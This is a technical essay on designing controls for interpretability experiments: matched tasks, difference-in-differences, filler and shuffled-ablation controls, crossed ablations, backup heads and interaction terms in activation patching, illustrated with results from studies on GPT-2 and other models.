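Suppose an experimenter suspects that a model gets two-hop questions wrong because it fails to identify the animal. In one condition, the experimenter adds the correct intermediate step to the prompt ("The animal is a spider"). In the control condition, the experimenter adds a filler sentence of the same length instead. Accuracy is 70% with the step and 55% with the filler, an apparent benefit of 15 points. But the intact model, with no added sentence, also scores 70%. The step added nothing, and the whole gap comes from the filler. (The model may still need the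 step. Perhaps it was already identifying the animals and getting the number of legs wrong.)

On the matched task, the added sentence only repeats something in the question, such as "The vehicle is a tricycle".

| | Intact | Step supplied | Filler | Step minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-dependent task | 70% | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Matched task | 85% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The difference-in-differences is 15 − 15 = 0, so the matched task exposes the false benefit even if nobody ran the intact condition. This works only because the filler cost both tasks the same. With T for the target intervention, C for the control and 0 for the intact condition, the estimate is the sum of two parts:

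(ST − SC) − (MT − MC) = [(ST − S0) − (MT − M0)] + [(S0 − SC) − (M0 − MC)].

The first bracketed term is the target intervention's extra benefit to the step-dependent task, and the second is the control's extra damage to that task. If the filler had lowered the matched task's score by only 5 points, the estimate would have been 10 points, all of it from the control. An experimenter needs the intact scores to separate that sum into its two parts, 0 and 10. The intact condition therefore belongs in every report, even though it cancels out of the triple difference.

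The damage is equal only in percentage points. In log-odds, the filler cost the matched task 0.89 and the step-dependent task 0.65.

### Fillers and paraphrases that lowered accuracy

Studies of long prompts suggest that padding used as a control can do damage of its own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether length harms a model even when the added text is not distracting. It padded questions with whitespace, and in another experiment it masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it but still counted its positions. Performance fell in both experiments, and the paper concluded that length alone does harm.

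*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) added the missing comparison, in which the same filler was left visible. The model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. At the greatest length, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96–99% of cases when the filler was visible, depending on the kind of filler, but in only 48–54% when it was masked. Masking leaves long gaps in the position numbers, and the model was not trained on such gaps. A researcher who used masked filler to control for length would have attributed the loss to length, although masking caused it.

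The same model also answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of padding.

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same kind of text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace did by far the most damage, even though it looks like the most neutral filler. Liu didn't test longer visible neutral text on MMLU, so length may still harm performance there. The damage from masking varied between models and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

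Filler that resembles the task is even riskier. When Liu filled the same positions with other statements about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used filler that contained other questions. With one filler, a Qwen model scored 91% when the real question came at the end and 3% when it came in the middle, while a DeepSeek model scored 94% at the end and 93% in the middle. When the real question was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers across five models matched the answer to a filler question. Similarly, "The animal is a horse" would be a bad control in the spider experiment because it supplies a wrong step.

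Even fillers with no relevant content can differ in their effects. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took written solutions to school mathematics problems and replaced the final sentence, which stated the answer, with one of three neutral sentences. Accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, 61% or 70%, depending on the sentence. Every filler lowered accuracy, so removing the answer probably did matter, but the choice of filler changed the size of the loss by up to 14 points. Using several fillers shows how much of a result depends on the wording.

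Rewording can be harmful too. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, shortened models' earlier reasoning into compact notes to see whether they would then reason more briefly. To check that brevity was the cause rather than rewriting in general, Hristov also had the reasoning paraphrased at 90–110% of its original length. The paraphrases left the length of later reasoning about the same, but the number of successful runs fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69. Hristov concludes that the control can't isolate the effect of length. In the main experiment, the compact notes hardly changed success, which went from 165 to 166 of 174 runs. Someone who saw only the two rewritten conditions would find success rates of 95% and 86%, and might conclude that compact notes improve performance. (The two rates also come from different sets of runs.)

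Interventions on activations have the same problem. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers added a direction to a model's activations to make a category labelled "social" more or less common in its stories. As a control, they added a random direction, which by itself lowered the outcome by 6.6 points at one strength. Compared with the random direction, steering upwards raised the outcome by 23.7 points and steering downwards lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about 17.1 and 24.4 points, so the choice of baseline determines whether steering upwards or downwards seems to have the stronger effect. The researchers report both comparisons and warn that a single random direction is a limited control.

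### What a control has to match

For a control to be of the same kind and size as the target intervention, it has to match it in several respects.

| What to match | Why it matters | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | A larger change may do more damage whatever it removes | Compare the norms of the changes, and their effects on unrelated prompts |
| Location | Some layers and positions are more fragile than others | Intervene in the same layers and at the same positions |
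| Number of components | Damage can grow faster than the number removed | Remove equally many from each layer |
| Text length | Added text moves later words and competes for attention | Count tokens, and keep the real question in the same place |
| Computation | Every extra token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers | Count tokens, samples and calls to other programs |

The size of a change to activations is usually measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, but two changes with the same norm can disturb a model very differently. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore used three controls for a method that steers a model along the average difference between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. One control was a random direction with the same norm, and another was a direction computed from the same examples with shuffled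 labels. The strictest was a direction that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The real direction moved the behaviour by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the average effect of each control was close to zero. A weak control can't explain that result, although each comparison used only 20 sampled directions.

A similar check is possible for the order in which a model works. Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a text in any order, and sometimes settle on an answer before finishing the reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) delayed either the answer or, as a control, a word of the reasoning that the model would have filled in at about the same time. LLaDA-8B's accuracy was 86.7% with no delay, 87.5% with the control and 90.0% with the answer delayed. The control displaced a median of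 115 of the model's other choices, compared with 81.5 for delaying the answer, so the control was the larger disturbance by this measure. Comparison with the no-delay accuracy also shows that the control did no net harm.

Matching the number and location of components doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance either. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, researchers ablated a set of attention heads that they suspected of carrying the bridge entity, and compared it with random sets of the same size from the same layers. The suspected heads raised the negative log-probability of the correct answer by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model and language, which was 39 to 89 times the effect of the random sets. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. But the random sets raised it by at most 0.053, so they hardly damaged the model at all, and can't show what strong but unspecific damage would do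 to two-hop questions. The main results also give the ablation loss only for two-hop questions. The researchers had single-hop questions in the same dataset, which could have served as a matched task. (The ratio is an unstable measure, too. For a smaller set of heads, the random effect was slightly negative, and no meaningful ratio existed.)

The control should also be the same for both tasks. If an experimenter draws a new random direction for each task, one task may get a more harmful direction than the other, and the difference in harm will enter the estimate. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this by using the same five random vectors in every format of the task. It also reports that the results varied very little between vectors compared with the main effects.

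### Shuffled ablations in an image classifier

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a control that exactly matches an ablation in size and location. MambaVision classifies images using attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence. Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average output x̄, which adds the change x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control shuffles the entries of that change, so (3, −1, 0, 2) might become (0, 2, 3, −1). Both changes have norm √14 and enter at the same point, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

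In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating block L2B4 did the most damage, lowering accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so the damage seems to come from the size and location of the change rather than from what the block computes. A standard ablation study, which lacks this control, would have ranked L2B4 as the most important block. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.049 less to 0.024 more.

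In this model, the damage from an ablation depends heavily on its location. Ablating either of two blocks changed the residual stream by about the same relative amount, 0.19, but one ablation reduced performance by 0.58 points and the other by 0.08. A control at the second block would have badly underestimated the general damage from intervening at the first.

A shuffled change might itself do damage, because it can put large values in channels that normally hold small ones. This happened in the first layer of DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, where the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled one a drop of 10.1. Kousar and Zia therefore tried another control for MambaVision, which keeps each entry in its place but randomly reverses some of the signs. It gave nearly the same results as shuffling, although it is less independent of the real ablation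 because about half the entries stay the same. They also tried resample ablation, which replaces the block's output with its output for a different image. This makes the change about √2 times as large, because both outputs vary, whereas the real ablation replaces the output with a fixed average. As expected, it did more damage than the real ablation.

Comparing an ablation with its shuffled version can detect the loss of a block's content, because the shuffled version does not always do as much damage. In other layers of DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage, and in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, it did up to 1.0 point more. However, the method needs several shuffles. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points, which fell to 0.32 with ten.

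Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its score by 20.6 points. Shuffling each block's change independently lowered it by only 4.2 points, but this also destroyed the alignment between the changes, which can add up when they point the same way. Using one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserved the alignment and increased the drop to 7.8 points. Removing the blocks still lowered the score by almost 13 points more than that, which suggests that together they carry important information that ablating them one at a time had not revealed.

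These controls don't match the direction of the change, and later layers may be especially sensitive to some directions for reasons unrelated to the block's function. The experiments also use only one task, image classification. They can separate a block's content from general disturbance, but without a matched task they can't link that content to a particular intermediate step.

### Matching computation as well as content

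Text length and computation are hard to separate when a model writes out its reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) considers three explanations for why written reasoning helps: the written steps themselves, the model's internal states, or the extra computation. It proposes six conditions to tell them apart.

| Condition | What the experimenter changes | What is lost without it |
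|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | The damage done by each control |
| Written intervention | The meaning of a written step | The test of the written steps |
| Written control | Equally much text, without the relevant content | An effect of meaning could be an effect of extra text |
| Internal intervention | The activations thought to carry the step | The test of the internal states |
| Internal control | Activations, with an untargeted change of equal cost | A specific effect could be general disturbance |
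| Computation only | The amount of computation | Extra computation could explain every gain |

The computation-only condition matters because filler can help a model as well as harm it. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless tokens preserved much of the gain from written reasoning on some tasks, presumably because they gave the model extra computation. In the worked example, a filler that helped would have hidden a benefit of supplying the step.

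To match computation across such different methods, Wang takes a weighted sum of the tokens generated, operations on stored activations, interventions, calls to checking programs and other tools, and alternative solutions explored. The experimenter then compares methods with about the same total. The weights are a judgement about how to equate, say, a generated token with a call to a checking program, so different weights could change which methods count as matched.

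Wang's results show why the separate conditions need reporting. On one set of generated problems, ablating the suspected internal state led to an average loss of 9.4 points across three models. The main results table describes this figure as the gap between the ablation and its control, but the table for individual models lists the same losses beside a separate "sham gap", which averages 3.9 points. If 9.4 points is the loss from the intact model and 3.9 is the part that exceeds the control, then the control alone lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points, more than half of the loss. The accuracies of the intact and control runs would show which description is correct, but neither table gives them.

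### Copying and arithmetic in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, using both a comparison task and control interventions. In the copying task, the model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Each task had 200 prompts.

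The study began when Huang found a mistake in existing code. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, and a further step mixes all 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. The code was supposed to ablate one head by setting 64 numbers to zero, but it did so after the mixing. This removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. Huang moved the intervention to before the mixing and measured the loss from ablating each of the 144 heads on the copying task. The results of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A control made with the faulty code would have had the same fault, so comparing it with the target would not have revealed the error. Huang's code now tests which numbers the intervention changes.

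The intact model copied correctly 99.5% of the time and never added correctly, so Huang measured log-probability in nats (natural-logarithm units) instead of accuracy. Huang used half the copying prompts to choose the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to measure the effect of removing each one. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its typical probability by about a third. This average doesn't show the effect of removing all five at once.

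Huang compared this loss with 1,000 random draws of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and with 1,000 draws from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the draws reached 0.412. The chosen heads clearly matter more to copying than most heads do.

The comparison with arithmetic tests whether they matter specifically to copying. Huang reports the loss on copying and the difference-in-differences, which together imply the loss on arithmetic. DistilGPT2 is a smaller model in the same family.

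| Heads ablated | Loss on copying | Implied loss on arithmetic | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, chosen | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| GPT-2 small, random | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2, chosen | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, about two thirds of the loss on copying also appeared on arithmetic. About 77 of the 1,000 random draws equalled or exceeded the difference between the tasks of 0.139 nats (p = 0.078). In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The chosen heads still did far more damage to copying than the controls did, but there was little evidence that the effect was specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, none of the random draws matched the difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

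These p-values measure how unusual the chosen heads are among the heads in the model. They don't test whether the difference would be zero over all possible prompts, which would require a confidence interval for the 0.139-nat difference. The random heads are also poorly matched to the chosen heads by layer. Four of the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, which contain only a sixth of the model's heads. Damage there might spread to every task through the later layers. Huang used heads from the same layers as a control for the loss on copying, but reports the difference between tasks only against heads drawn from the whole model.

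Zeroing heads also adds uncertainty, as Huang acknowledges, because the zeros themselves can do damage. Li and Janson found this in the same model. The control zeroes random heads too, but zeros may be further from the normal output of some heads than of others, so the control doesn't necessarily remove this effect.

### Was arithmetic a fair matched task?

When accuracy is already 0%, log-probability can still fall, but a fall is hard to interpret if the model had no ability to lose. GPT-2 small gave the correct sum an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, or a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700. This is much worse than guessing evenly among the 39 possible sums (2 to 40), which would score −3.66 nats, or 1 in 39.

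The implied loss of 0.273 nats lowers the typical probability from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,200. The starting probability is too low for this to be the loss of an ability to add. The ablation may have made the model less likely to write any number after an equals sign. If so, the comparison subtracted a change in output format from the loss on copying, and the resulting 0.139 nats could underestimate or overestimate the damage specific to copying.

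The same objection applies to the positive result, because DistilGPT2 also scored 0% on arithmetic, with an average log-probability of −7.38 nats. Intervening on its chosen heads hardly changed the probability of the correct sums. This is some evidence that the intervention doesn't disrupt the model's output generally, but it doesn't show that abilities the model does have were left intact. So the failure in GPT-2 small is not good evidence that its heads are unspecific, and the success in DistilGPT2 is weaker evidence of specificity than the p-value suggests.

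A partial remedy is to measure how the model divides its probability among only the 39 possible sums. A general drop in the probability of numbers would then cancel out. But if the model can't identify the correct sum, it still has no ability for the intervention to damage, and the experiment needs a different task.

A closer match would keep the format of the copying prompts but remove the need to look back. For example, the prompt could be "table green river stone. Monday Tuesday Wednesday", with "Thursday" as the correct next word. It still has four words, a full stop and three more words, but the answer comes from a sequence the model probably knows. An experimenter would first have to check that GPT-2 small completes such prompts about as confidently as it copies, and then ablate the same heads. For both tasks, the control would be to ablate random heads from the same layers.

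## Crossing two interventions in one experiment

Huang removed five copying heads from GPT-2 small one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing two together. Each head might matter little because another can do the same job, or matter a great deal but only while another head supplies its input. A different 2-by-2 table can settle this, where both factors are interventions and the task stays the same.

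Call the two components A and B. The experimenter runs the same prompts through the intact network, the network without A, the network without B, and the network without both. With L for the loss in each case, the interaction is

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B).

The interaction between A and B is zero if the losses from ablating each alone add up to the loss from ablating both. It equals the loss from ablating A when B is ablated, minus the loss from ablating A when B is intact. This is a difference-in-differences with the state of B in place of the task.

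A crossed ablation tests whether two components replace each other or depend on each other, whereas the task-by-intervention estimate measures where a component matters. The crossed design has the advantage that a difference between two sets of prompts can't produce the interaction, because the experimenter sets both factors and runs every prompt in all four cells. However, it can't show by itself that either component has anything to do with "spider".

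### Two routes, or two links in one route

Here are three invented results for the question about the web-spinning animal.

| If the truth is that ... | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either component is enough (OR) | 80% | 79% | 78% | 20% | 60 − 1 − 2 = 57 |
| the answer needs both (AND) | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60 − 60 − 60 = −60 |
| the losses add up | 80% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 25 − 10 − 15 = 0 |

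In the OR case, A and B can each supply "spider". An experimenter who ablated them in separate runs would find losses of 1 and 2 points and might conclude that the model needs neither. In the AND case, A identifies the animal and B uses the result to look up the number of legs. Ablating A leaves B without the input it needs, so ablating B as well causes no further loss.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* drew this distinction and linked it to whether the experiment removes a component or restores it. In the OR case, removing A from the intact network lowers accuracy by only 1 point, but restoring A to the network that lacks both components raises accuracy from 20% to 78%. In the AND case, removing A lowers accuracy by 60 points, and restoring it does not raise accuracy at all.

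*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) contains a real OR case. A model that reads pictures had to answer with the letter of one of several panels. Information about the right panel travelled from a word naming a shape to a colon later in the prompt, either directly or through the words in between. The model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases when only the direct route was blocked, 90.6% when only the indirect route was blocked, and 25.3% when both were blocked. Relative to 100% for the unblocked model, the losses are 0.3, 9.4 and 74.7 points, so the interaction is 74.7 − (0.3 + 9.4) = 65 points.

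A negative interaction is harder to interpret because a floor also produces one. If 20% is the guessing rate, any two ablations that each destroy the model's ability will give the AND row, whether or not the components form a chain. Milder ablations help because they keep accuracy above the floor. Suppose a task takes two recalls, each with a 90% success rate, and ablating A or B halves the success rate of one of them. Accuracy falls from 81% to 40.5% under either ablation. If the recalls fail independently, it falls to 20.25% under both, so the interaction is −20.25 points in accuracy but zero in log accuracy. Sternberg's expectation that separate stages have additive effects therefore holds for the logarithm of accuracy. If A and B are instead two links in one route that provides half the correct answers, ablating either or both reduces accuracy to 40.5%, and the interaction is negative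 on both scales.

A large positive interaction could also come from general damage. A network may tolerate one disturbance of a given size but fail under two, even if the components have unrelated functions. One can control for this by crossing A with random components that lower the score about as much as B does when ablated alone. If ablating A and a random component together also lowers the score by 60 points, the OR explanation loses most of its support.

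All four cells have to come from actual runs. Recording what each component adds to the residual stream in the intact network and subtracting both contributions would be faster, but it assumes that the interaction between the components is zero. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that ablating a head changes the input to the MLP block that follows, and therefore the block's output, whereas a calculation with stored activations leaves that output unchanged.

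*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the effect of ablating a head and an MLP block together with the sum of their separate effects, for three such pairs. In two of the pairs, the block came before the head, so ablating the head could not affect what the block computed. An interaction was still possible because ablating the block changes the head's input, and later layers combine the outputs of both. But three pairs picked by an arbitrary rule can't show how common such interactions are.

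### When a backup hides a step that the model uses

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found the OR pattern in GPT-2 small. They studied prompts such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which should continue with "Bob". They identified three attention heads that copy "Bob" to the output and named them Name Movers. When they ablated all three, other heads did much of the copying instead, although ablating those heads one at a time in the intact network had shown little effect. The researchers found these Backup Name Movers only because they ablated whole groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what each group did.

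In the same year, McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon the Hydra effect. Researchers also call it self-repair. In their experiments on factual recall, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate.

Suppose the target component normally supplies "spider", and a second component can supply it when the target fails. The task-by-intervention design might then give these results.

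| | Intact | Without target | Without backup | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-dependent task | 80% | 78% | 79% | 25% |
| Matched task | 82% | 81% | 81% | 79% |

With the backup in place, the target ablation lowers the score on the step-dependent task by 2 points and on the matched task by 1, so the difference-in-differences is 1 point. With the backup already removed, the same ablation lowers the scores by 54 and 2 points, so the difference-in-differences is 52 points. The first estimate shows only that the model can do the step-dependent task almost as well without one particular source of the step.

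The four accuracies can't show whether the backup was active in the intact network or started working only after the ablation. To find out, the experimenter has to measure what the backup contributes to the output with and without the target.

### The interaction inside activation patching

Crossed interventions also occur in experiments that seem to involve only one intervention. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that activation patching on a single component is part of a 2-by-2 experiment. The two factors are the component and its bypass, which is the information that reaches later layers without going through the component. Each can carry values from the clean prompt or the corrupted one.

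| | Component from clean prompt | Component from corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass from clean prompt | Y(clean) | Y(component corrupted) |
| Bypass from corrupted prompt | Y(component restored) | Y(corrupted) |

Y is the output that the experimenter measures. Researchers usually patch a corrupted value into the clean run and record the damage, which compares the two cells in the top row. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Patching a clean value into the corrupted run compares the two cells in the bottom row and gives the pure indirect effect, or PIE, which flows only through the component. The difference between the rows is the interaction, INT, so

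NIE = PIE + INT.

A toy calculation shows where INT comes from. Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by the bypass's value, and corruption changes the component from 3 to 1 and the bypass from 5 to 2. The output is 15 when both are clean, 5 when only the component is corrupted, 6 when only the bypass is corrupted, and 2 when both are corrupted. Corrupting the component lowers the output by 10 in the clean run, but restoring it raises the output by only 4 in the corrupted run. INT is the difference between these effects, 6, which equals the change in the component times the change in the bypass, 2 × 3. If the output were the sum of the two values, corrupting or restoring the component would change it by 2 in either run, and INT would be 0.

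In a transformer, the later layers do something more complicated than multiply two numbers, but a similar formula holds:

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B.

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass, and H is the output's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is zero if corruption leaves either part unchanged, or if the later layers are linear in their inputs. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar.

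A positive INT means that the component matters more when its bypass is clean, which suggests dependence, and a negative INT suggests redundancy. In the formula for joint losses given earlier, however, a positive interaction suggests redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the first convention for one component against its bypass and the second for pairs of components.

### What the interaction does to a ranking of heads

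Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the Alice-and-Bob task, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts used new names and repeated none of them. They measured the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Logits are the raw scores that a network assigns to words before turning them into probabilities. Each extra logit of lead multiplies the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's by about 2.7. In the table, "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9.

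| Head | What it does | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| L10H10 | Backs up the copying heads | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| L5H5 | Helps locate the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of the model's 144 heads but ranks only 12th under the usual direction of patching. Four backup heads that behave like L9H9 rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th under the usual direction. L5H5, by contrast, has a PIE of almost zero because it helps only when other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name. An experimenter looking for an intermediate step could overlook either head by patching in only one direction.

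The two directions sometimes agree. For prompts that differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE across the heads of GPT-2 small was 0.996. It was 0.51 for Alice-and-Bob prompts with new names, and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium. Researchers often test their methods on artificial transformers compiled from known programs, but these tests are unlikely to reveal the disagreement, because 99 of the 129 such transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked had practically no interaction anywhere.

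The known circuit for the task has 26 attention heads. Researchers often judge such a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 logits |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 logits |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 logits |

Ablating all the heads does less harm than ablating only the circuit, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads help the model by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, and the usual evaluation of a circuit measures only this effect. When the circuit is ablated, the same heads push the output towards the wrong name by 1.08 logits, so the interaction is −2.52 logits.

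The AND pattern is clearer in pairs of heads. Ablating L5H5 causes a loss of 1.08 logits, and ablating L8H6, a later head that uses the location of the repeated name, causes a loss of 1.21. Their interaction is −0.50, which implies a joint loss of about 1.79 rather than the 2.30 expected if the two effects added. All 36 pairs of this kind had negative interactions.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Two of its early MLP blocks partly compensate for each other's loss. Ablating them separately reduces performance by 0.374 and 0.517 logits, and ablating both reduces it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216. Earlier work had described the early MLP blocks mostly as a chain, and other pairs among them did have the negative interactions expected from a chain.

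### Whether to remove the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing interactions from NIE, even ones researchers did not know were there, because each way of doing so causes its own errors. When heads are ranked by PIE, eight of the nine that help locate the repeated name drop out of the top 26. Using more similar prompts shrinks INT, but if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, all four heads of L5H5's type, including L5H5 itself, drop out of the top 26. The only methods sure to account for every interaction would test all combinations of components, and even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples.

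They recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic. A large INT is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt and on the state of the rest of the model, so a ranking based on one direction of patching may miss part of the mechanism.

This seems right, but the diagnosis isn't very specific. Three of the four backup heads that resemble L9H9 have a negative INT, as backups should, yet ablating the Name Movers hardly changes their effect. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT close to zero, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the Name Movers are ablated. The sign of a single head's INT can therefore justify running a crossed ablation but can't replace it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their values largely because the roles of these heads were already known from earlier research, and they acknowledge that this is true of few circuits.

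### Backup heads and opposing heads

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) crossed ablations of whole groups of heads on the same task. The groups were the three primary Name Movers, the eight backups, and two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have begun to copy. Erramilli replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over prompts of the same type and measured the fall in Bob's lead over Alice.

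| Groups crossed | Primary heads removed | Other group removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup | 0.463 | 0.350 | 1.869 | 1.055 |
| Primary and negative | 0.304 | −2.270 | −0.136 | 1.830 |

(The figures for the primary heads differ because the top row uses one type of prompt and the bottom row averages eight.)

The top row shows the Hydra effect. Removing the backups causes a drop of 0.35 logits while the primary heads work and about 1.41 once they are gone. Figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the backups contribute unevenly. In their results, the interactions between the primary heads and each of the eight backups add up to about 1.06 logits, and 0.60 of that comes from a single head, L11H2, which pushes the output towards the wrong name in the intact network and towards the right one after the primary heads have gone. The close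 match with Erramilli's 1.055 is partly luck, since the two studies used different prompts and replacement values.

The bottom row has an even larger interaction, but it doesn't involve backup. Removing the negative heads raises Bob's lead by 2.27 logits when the primary heads are present, because the negative heads suppress the copied name. With the primary heads gone, there is much less to suppress, and the lead rises by only 0.44. Removing the primary heads lowers the lead by 0.30 logits when the negative heads are present and by 2.13 when they are absent. The drop is smaller when they are present because their suppression eases once the copying stops, which offsets most of the damage. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that a network has two routes to the answer. The experimenter also has to look at the single effects, where a negative loss like −2.27 is a sign that one group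 opposes the other.

The order of the interactions was the same for all eight types of prompt, and it stayed the same when Erramilli used zeros as the replacement value. But with zeros, the reported figures imply that removing only the primary heads slightly raised Bob's lead, by about 0.12 logits. Someone who had run only that ablation would have concluded that the main copying heads do nothing useful.

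Erramilli also tested whether the interactions help predict the effects of ablating subsets of heads that were not used to fit the model. A model with separate effects for each group was off by 0.386 logits on average. Adding the primary–negative interaction reduced the error to 0.259, while adding the primary–backup interaction reduced it only to 0.377, probably because backup matters most when nearly all the primary heads are ablated. Pairwise interactions don't explain everything, since a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits remained when the heads' outputs were replaced with average values, and 0.60 when they were replaced with zeros.

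### Overlapping parts of one decision

The floor problem comes up in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which examines how a model uses an answer from a tool, such as a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 when the correct answer is 127. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the value it was shown on 28 of 60 problems (0.467). Kawada and Kellis then replaced activations in layers 19 to 30 with those from a run in which the model did not accept the value. Replacing all of them lowered acceptance to zero.

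To find which part of the activations mattered, Kawada and Kellis split them in two and swapped each part separately. One split used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes activations as a combination of learned features. Swapping the part described by the 25 strongest features in each layer changed acceptance by −0.35, which is 75% of the full effect of −0.467. They report an interaction of +0.28, which implies that swapping the remainder changed acceptance by about −0.40, since −0.467 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.28. The interaction is positive because they calculate it from changes in acceptance; calculated from losses, it would be −0.28.

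Acceptance started at 0.467 and could not fall below zero, so the joint fall could not reach 0.75, the sum of the separate falls of 0.35 and 0.40. An interaction of 0.28 is therefore the smallest that was arithmetically possible. The result shows that both parts of the split carry information about the decision. They may work together, as in an AND case, where disrupting either part is nearly enough to stop the model from accepting the value, or their effects might have added up if acceptance had had room to fall further. A measure without a floor, such as the log-odds of the shown value against the correct one, could help to separate these explanations.

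The result was much cleaner when Kawada and Kellis separated the word directions described earlier from everything else. Swapping the word directions changed nothing, swapping the rest had the full effect, and the interaction was zero. The floor limits this conclusion too, because a backup role for the word directions would show only after the rest had been swapped, when acceptance was already zero. Qwen3-8B provides a better test because its acceptance stayed above zero. Swapping the rest reduced the number of accepted values from 25 to 15 out of 60, and swapping the word directions as well reduced it to 13, so any backup role for the word directions is weak.

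### A robot with two texts to follow

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) crossed two interventions on text instead of activations. They studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It receives a camera image and an instruction such as "turn on the stove", writes a short chain of reasoning about what to do, and then produces the next ten movements. The model may or may not act on this written intermediate step.

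The intervention replaced object names, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Trinh and colleagues could apply it to the instruction, the chain, or both. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot can't infer its goal from the image. Each cell has 600 attempts.

| | Correct chain | Corrupted chain | Cost of corrupting the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% | 20.8 points |
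| Corrupted instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% | 47.8 points |

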